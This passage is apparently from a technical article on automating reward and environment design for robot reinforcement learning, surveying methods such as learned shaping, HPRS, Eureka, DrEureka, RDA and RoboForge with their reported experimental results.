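2. It pairs each value with its sensations in that state, and fits a formula that predicts value from sensations.
3. It clears its table of values and starts a new task. Whenever it reaches a new state, the formula supplies a starting value.
4. Reinforcement learning corrects these values as usual.

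Suppose places at 20 degrees turned out to be worth 100 and places at 30 degrees turned out to be worth 300. A straight-line formula predicts 200 at 25 degrees and 220 at 26, so in a new building the robot tries the warmer of two doorways first. Using these predictions as starting values has the same effect as a potential-based shaping reward, so a bad prediction can slow the robot down but doesn't change the best policy.

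*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) reports a simulated test of the method. A learner had to steer a rod around obstacles until its tip touched a target. It could slide the rod one unit along its length in either direction or turn it by 10 degrees. Each move gave a reward of -1, and reaching the target gave 1,000. The learner practised in workspaces of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units and was then tested in one of 40 by 40, where the rod has up to 57,600 combinations of position and angle. The shortest solution took 69 moves.

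Five beacons gave off signals that weakened with distance, and sensors at the rod's tip read each signal separately. In one layout, the first beacon sat on the target and the other four stood in random places. In the other, one beacon stood to the left of the target, one above it and one to its right, and the remaining two stood in random places. The learner had to find out which signals predicted value.

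Without practice, the robot needed more than 100,000 moves to reach the target for the first time. With a beacon on the target, one small practice task reduced this to about 70,000 at most, and six reduced it to between 20,000 and 40,000. With three beacons around the target, a single practice task reduced it to about 25,000 or fewer. A more complicated prediction formula made little difference.

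Even 20,000 moves is about 290 times the length of the shortest solution. The advantage also lasted only for the first few attempts. After that, the practised learner took about as many attempts to settle on a good route as a learner whose values all started at 500, and slightly more than one whose values started at 0. Konidaris and colleagues suggest it had to unlearn some overoptimistic predictions.

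A learned shaping reward can also mislead the learner. In another test, a single beacon always stood on the target during practice but not in the large workspace. Practice still helped if the beacon's new position depended more on the target than on chance. When the position was completely random, the learner could take nearly four times as long to reach the target as it did without practice, and more practice made this worse.

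With this method, nobody has to write a reward for intermediate progress, but a person still has to choose the practice tasks, a task reward that works the same way in all of them, the form of the prediction formula, and the sensations. Konidaris and Barto expected choosing the sensations to be the hardest part. In the rod experiment, the researchers also placed the beacons. The learner made 100 or 150 attempts at each practice task, which would take a physical robot a long time.

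### From written requirements to a reward

A designer who finds it hard to write a reward may still be able to list what the robot should do. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns such a list into a shaping reward. HPRS stands for hierarchical potential-based reward shaping.

The designer writes each requirement as a keyword followed by a condition. "Ensure" marks a safety rule that must always hold. "Achieve" marks a target to reach once, and "conquer" marks a target to reach and keep. "Encourage" marks a comfort rule, which should hold as often as possible. For a car on a track, the requirements are one safety rule (never touch the walls), one target (complete a lap) and five comfort rules (keep near the centre, stay above a minimum speed, stay below a maximum speed, steer gently, and change the controls smoothly).

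At each step, the program gives the safety rule a score $S$ of 1 or 0. The target score $T$ and the comfort scores $C_1$ to $C_5$ can take any value from 0, for the worst violation, to 1. Applied to this car, the formula in Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, gives each state the potential

$$\Psi(s) = S + S\,T + S\,T\,(C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4 + C_5).$$

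If the car is halfway round, has not touched a wall, and scores 1 on four of the five comfort rules and 0 on the fifth, its potential is $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3.5$. If it hits a wall, $S$ becomes 0 and the potential drops to 0, however smoothly the car was driving. In an ordinary weighted sum, several comfort scores could outweigh the crash. The shaping reward for each move is the change in potential, $\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$. The task reward is 1 when the car meets its target and 0 otherwise.

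Berducci and colleagues compared this reward with expert-written ones on eight simulated tasks. The figures in *HPRS* come from 500 test runs per task. The last two columns count safe runs that reached the target, with less credit for those that broke comfort rules.

| Task | Safe and reached target: expert | Safe and reached target: HPRS | With comfort: expert | With comfort: HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
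| Cart and pole with an obstacle | 78% | 87% | 75% | 84% |
| Moon lander with an obstacle | 72% | 91% | 72% | 89% |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99% | 96% | 51% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29% | 85% | 17% | 44% |
| Driving a lap | 74% | 73% | 20% | 33% |
| Following another car | 97% | 99% | 34% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot | 96% | 90% | 23% | 44% |
| Humanoid | 99% | 74% | 23% | 28% |

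The automatic reward did much better on rough ground and clearly worse on the humanoid, which failed to reach its target safely in about a quarter of runs. It also spared the designers from choosing weights, a choice that can matter a lot. When the researchers added up weighted scores instead, the four-legged robot reached its target safely in 73 per cent of runs with equal weights, but in only 7 per cent when the target had half the weight of safety and comfort had half the weight of the target.

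The gain in comfort is slightly puzzling, because a potential shouldn't change which policy is best and the task reward doesn't depend on comfort. The car controlled itself smoothly 70 per cent of the time with the comfort rules in the potential and 32 per cent without them. Perhaps many policies complete the lap equally well, and the potential steers learning toward the smoother ones. The discount factor may also contribute. The proof covers learning without discounting, but the 2021 paper's settings include a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, the change in potential equals the safe shaping reward plus a bonus of $0.01\,\Psi(s')$ at every step, which favours comfortable states.

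The team also ran the trained policies on physical one-tenth-scale cars. One car completed a lap and another followed a leading vehicle at a comfortable distance, but these were demonstrations, with no comparison to expert rewards.

The designer still has to decide which requirements matter, what counts as "gentle" steering, and how to measure things like progress around the lap. The program also needs measurements that change gradually, because a true-or-false condition gives the robot little guidance. The tasks had up to seven requirements, but the researchers note that a self-driving car must consider more than 200 rules.

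### Language models that write rewards

A language model can take over the job of turning a goal into something a program can measure. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of each task in words and the simulator code that defines the available measurements. GPT-4 then wrote the reward as a program. Each search had five rounds, and a round went as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
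2. The system trains a policy with each of them in simulation.
3. A measure of success, which people have supplied, scores every policy.
4. The system picks the best reward and summarises how its parts and the success score changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses this summary to write the next 16 versions.

The summary helps GPT-4 find the part of the reward that needs changing. For example, if a penalty for spinning too fast stays the same throughout training, it probably isn't affecting the robot and needs a different scale. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the success scores, average performance on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

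Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. Eureka had an advantage because its search chose rewards using the same success measure that decided the result, but the experts had one too, because the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit their rewards.

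Ma and colleagues found that, on the tasks they tried, starting the search from an expert's reward worked better than using either the search or the expert's reward alone. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

The method has two main drawbacks. First, five searches per task meant up to 400 training runs. At an hour each on a physical robot, those runs would take nearly 17 days without a pause, so this kind of search is practical only in simulation. Second, somebody still has to supply the measure of success, which may leave out part of what people want. For example, a simulated humanoid that Eureka trained to run was fast but less stable than it could have been. After a person described the faults in words and GPT-4 revised the reward, the humanoid ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its new gait.

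A reward that works in simulation can fail completely on a physical robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, therefore also had GPT-4 help with the simulated physics. They first told it to include safety terms in the reward, such as a penalty for straining the motors. A program then varied one physical property at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the resulting policy still worked. Given these ranges, GPT-4 chose which properties to vary at random during training and by how much. It produced 16 set-ups, and the researchers tested the policies from all of them on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1. The robot was supposed to walk at 2 metres a second along a 5-metre track.

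| Training set-up | Speed (metres per second) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no variation in physics | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka without the tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Eureka had neither the safety instructions nor the varied physics. With DrEureka's reward alone, the robot walked almost as well as with the human design, so the safety instructions probably account for much of the difference. Varying the physics helped further, but only within sensible ranges. Without the tested ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many triggered the robot's motor protection.

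In 20-second trials on a robot hand, DrEureka's 16 policies turned a cube an average of 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The best of the 16 turned it 9.39 radians. But DrEureka's policies held the cube for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the hand with the human design never dropped it. DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no human design for comparison. In the laboratory, with a person at the centre of a loose tether, the robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, one policy worked for more than four minutes.

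DrEureka took over designing the reward and the physical variation. People still had to build the simulator, describe the task and the safety terms, and define success. They also had to test the 16 policies, because the system could not predict which would work best on the real robot.

Researchers have since changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises it as a tree of possible reward programs and compares the results with Eureka, rerun on newer, cheaper models. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids repeated training by having a model revise its code after a single trial. This is much faster and cheaper, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from extensive reinforcement learning.

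### Judging behaviour from video

Eureka's summaries contain only numbers, so two very different failures can look the same. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package there. The success measure recorded that the package had arrived, so the search had no signal to correct the throw.

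The RDA system uses GPT-5, a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, standing behind it, keeping contact and pushing it. It then writes several reward programs, and the system trains a policy with each. GPT-5 uses videos of the results to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. The reward program with the highest average score goes into the next round, where GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the reward code to fix the faults it found.

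Suppose a humanoid reaches the package and delivers it, but throws it. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.2 for the four subtasks would average 0.55, and the two low scores would show where the reward needs work. A simple measure of delivery would give the same policy a perfect score.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, all in simulation. Each run had 5 rounds, with 4 reward programs per round for the tabletop tasks and 8 for the humanoid tasks. On the tabletop tasks, RDA scored 0.95 for following instructions and 0.90 for success. Both RDA and Eureka did much better than expert-written rewards, but only RDA completed the hardest task, plugging in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, the expert rewards mostly failed. RDA and Eureka had similar success rates, but RDA followed the instructions more closely.

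GPT-4.1, another vision-language model, scored how well each policy followed instructions by rating five videos of it. If both models tend to make the same error, such as missing a brief loss of contact, the reward's score could improve without the behaviour improving. Having a person watch the videos would be a better check, but slower.

Video can also supply the reward directly during practice. Lee and colleagues describe other researchers who trained models to estimate progress from demonstrations or used vision-language models to judge it. They object that such models require a lot of computation to run inside fast simulators and are hard to correct when the robot misbehaves. If a model took a tenth of a second per judgement, scoring all 50 million steps of one tabletop training run would take 58 days. RDA avoids this delay because it uses a small program to compute the reward at each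 step and judges only sample videos after training.

The objection about speed is weaker for a physical robot. An arm that receives ten commands a second makes only 36,000 moves in an hour, and a model that took a tenth of a second to judge each move could keep up. A real robot also lacks the exact object positions that RDA's reward programs read from the simulator, so a camera may be the only practical way to measure progress. But the robot could then earn a false reward at every step if a hand covers the object or the object looks inserted when it isn't.

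RDA doesn't need a numerical success measure during the search because it uses the video scores to choose the reward. People still have to write an instruction that covers everything they care about, because if they only ask for the package to reach the target, throwing it is a correct solution.

### Who designs everything else?

In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024), Park, Margolis and Agrawal argued that researchers had focused too narrowly on automating rewards. Engineers also decide what a robot observes, what its actions mean, where it starts, when an attempt ends and how the simulated world varies. Park and colleagues call all of this "environment shaping". They consider it the main obstacle to a robot that could be given a task in the evening and learn it by morning.

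They tested the claim on three standard simulated tasks by replacing one design choice at a time with a simpler version, such as raw motor torques instead of target joint positions. Higher scores are better, and each column has its own scale.

| Change to the training set-up | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Task reward only | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
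| Raw motor torques as actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Whole simulator state as observation | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Failed attempts don't end early | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| One starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

Removing the shaped reward did less harm to the humanoid than removing the chosen observations or actions. Several choices were indispensable for the hand. A system that designs only rewards therefore relies on a lot of earlier human work, including in the benchmarks researchers use to test it.

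The choices also depend on each other. Park and colleagues had Eureka design different parts of the four-legged robot's training, using GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates. The human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 when it designed only the observations and 0.982 when it designed only the actions. The score fell to 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations together, and to 0.536 when it designed the reward and actions together. When GPT-4 designed all three, it produced no working code.

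One reason may be the number of combinations. If there are ten plausible versions of each part, 80 candidates are plenty for one part but cover less than a tenth of the 1,000 ways to combine three. Improving one part at a time doesn't solve this. Park and colleagues found set-ups that no single change could improve, but that could be improved by changing two to four parts at once.

DrEureka's results support their argument, since a reward designed for simulation failed on the physical robot. Its designers considered a joint search over rewards and physics too demanding, so they handled one after the other. AURA's language model later designed both, but only within parameters that people had chosen.

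The latest language models can revise more of the set-up at once. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboForge, which uses GPT-6 Astra to design both a reward and a reference motion, a detailed movement for the policy to imitate. After training, GPT-6 Astra examines the simulated robot's behaviour and decides whether to change the motion, the reward or both. In one case, a four-legged robot had to walk with high steps. The first motion lifted two diagonally opposite feet together, and the rear legs kept giving way. GPT-6 Astra changed the motion to lift one foot at a time and shift the body to keep its balance.

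RoboForge allows at most three training runs per task, far fewer than Eureka's 400. On 19 tasks with four robots, its policies got an average rating of 3.97 from 57 raters, compared with 3.60 when the first motion stayed fixed and 2.10 for a method like Eureka. The 2.10 is weak evidence against Eureka because the method tested had only two rounds of two candidates. The study didn't include expert-written rewards. When the researchers removed the prescribed procedure and just asked GPT-6 Astra to solve each task, it introduced reference motions in 16 of the 19 and got an average rating of 3.61.

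These results make Park and colleagues' finding about GPT-4 look dated, but they don't overturn it. People had written the learning algorithm and a common template for the robots' observations and control, so GPT-6 Astra didn't have to design everything. Li and colleagues also had it design the body of a small robot gorilla with eight motors. Its design passed 15 of 23 checks for problems such as colliding parts, while GPT-5.5's passed 4. People corrected the remaining faults, then printed and assembled the robot, which walked and waved using policies trained in simulation.

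Other recent robots avoid much of the problem. The HIL-SERL arms needed no shaping reward. GR00T 2 is a large model that can learn new tasks from few demonstrations, which Park and colleagues thought in 2024 was still far off. For handling tasks, showing the robot what to do can therefore take less work than building a simulator in which another machine could shape it. Demonstrations are less useful for legged robots like those in the RoboForge study, because these robots are hard for a person to control.
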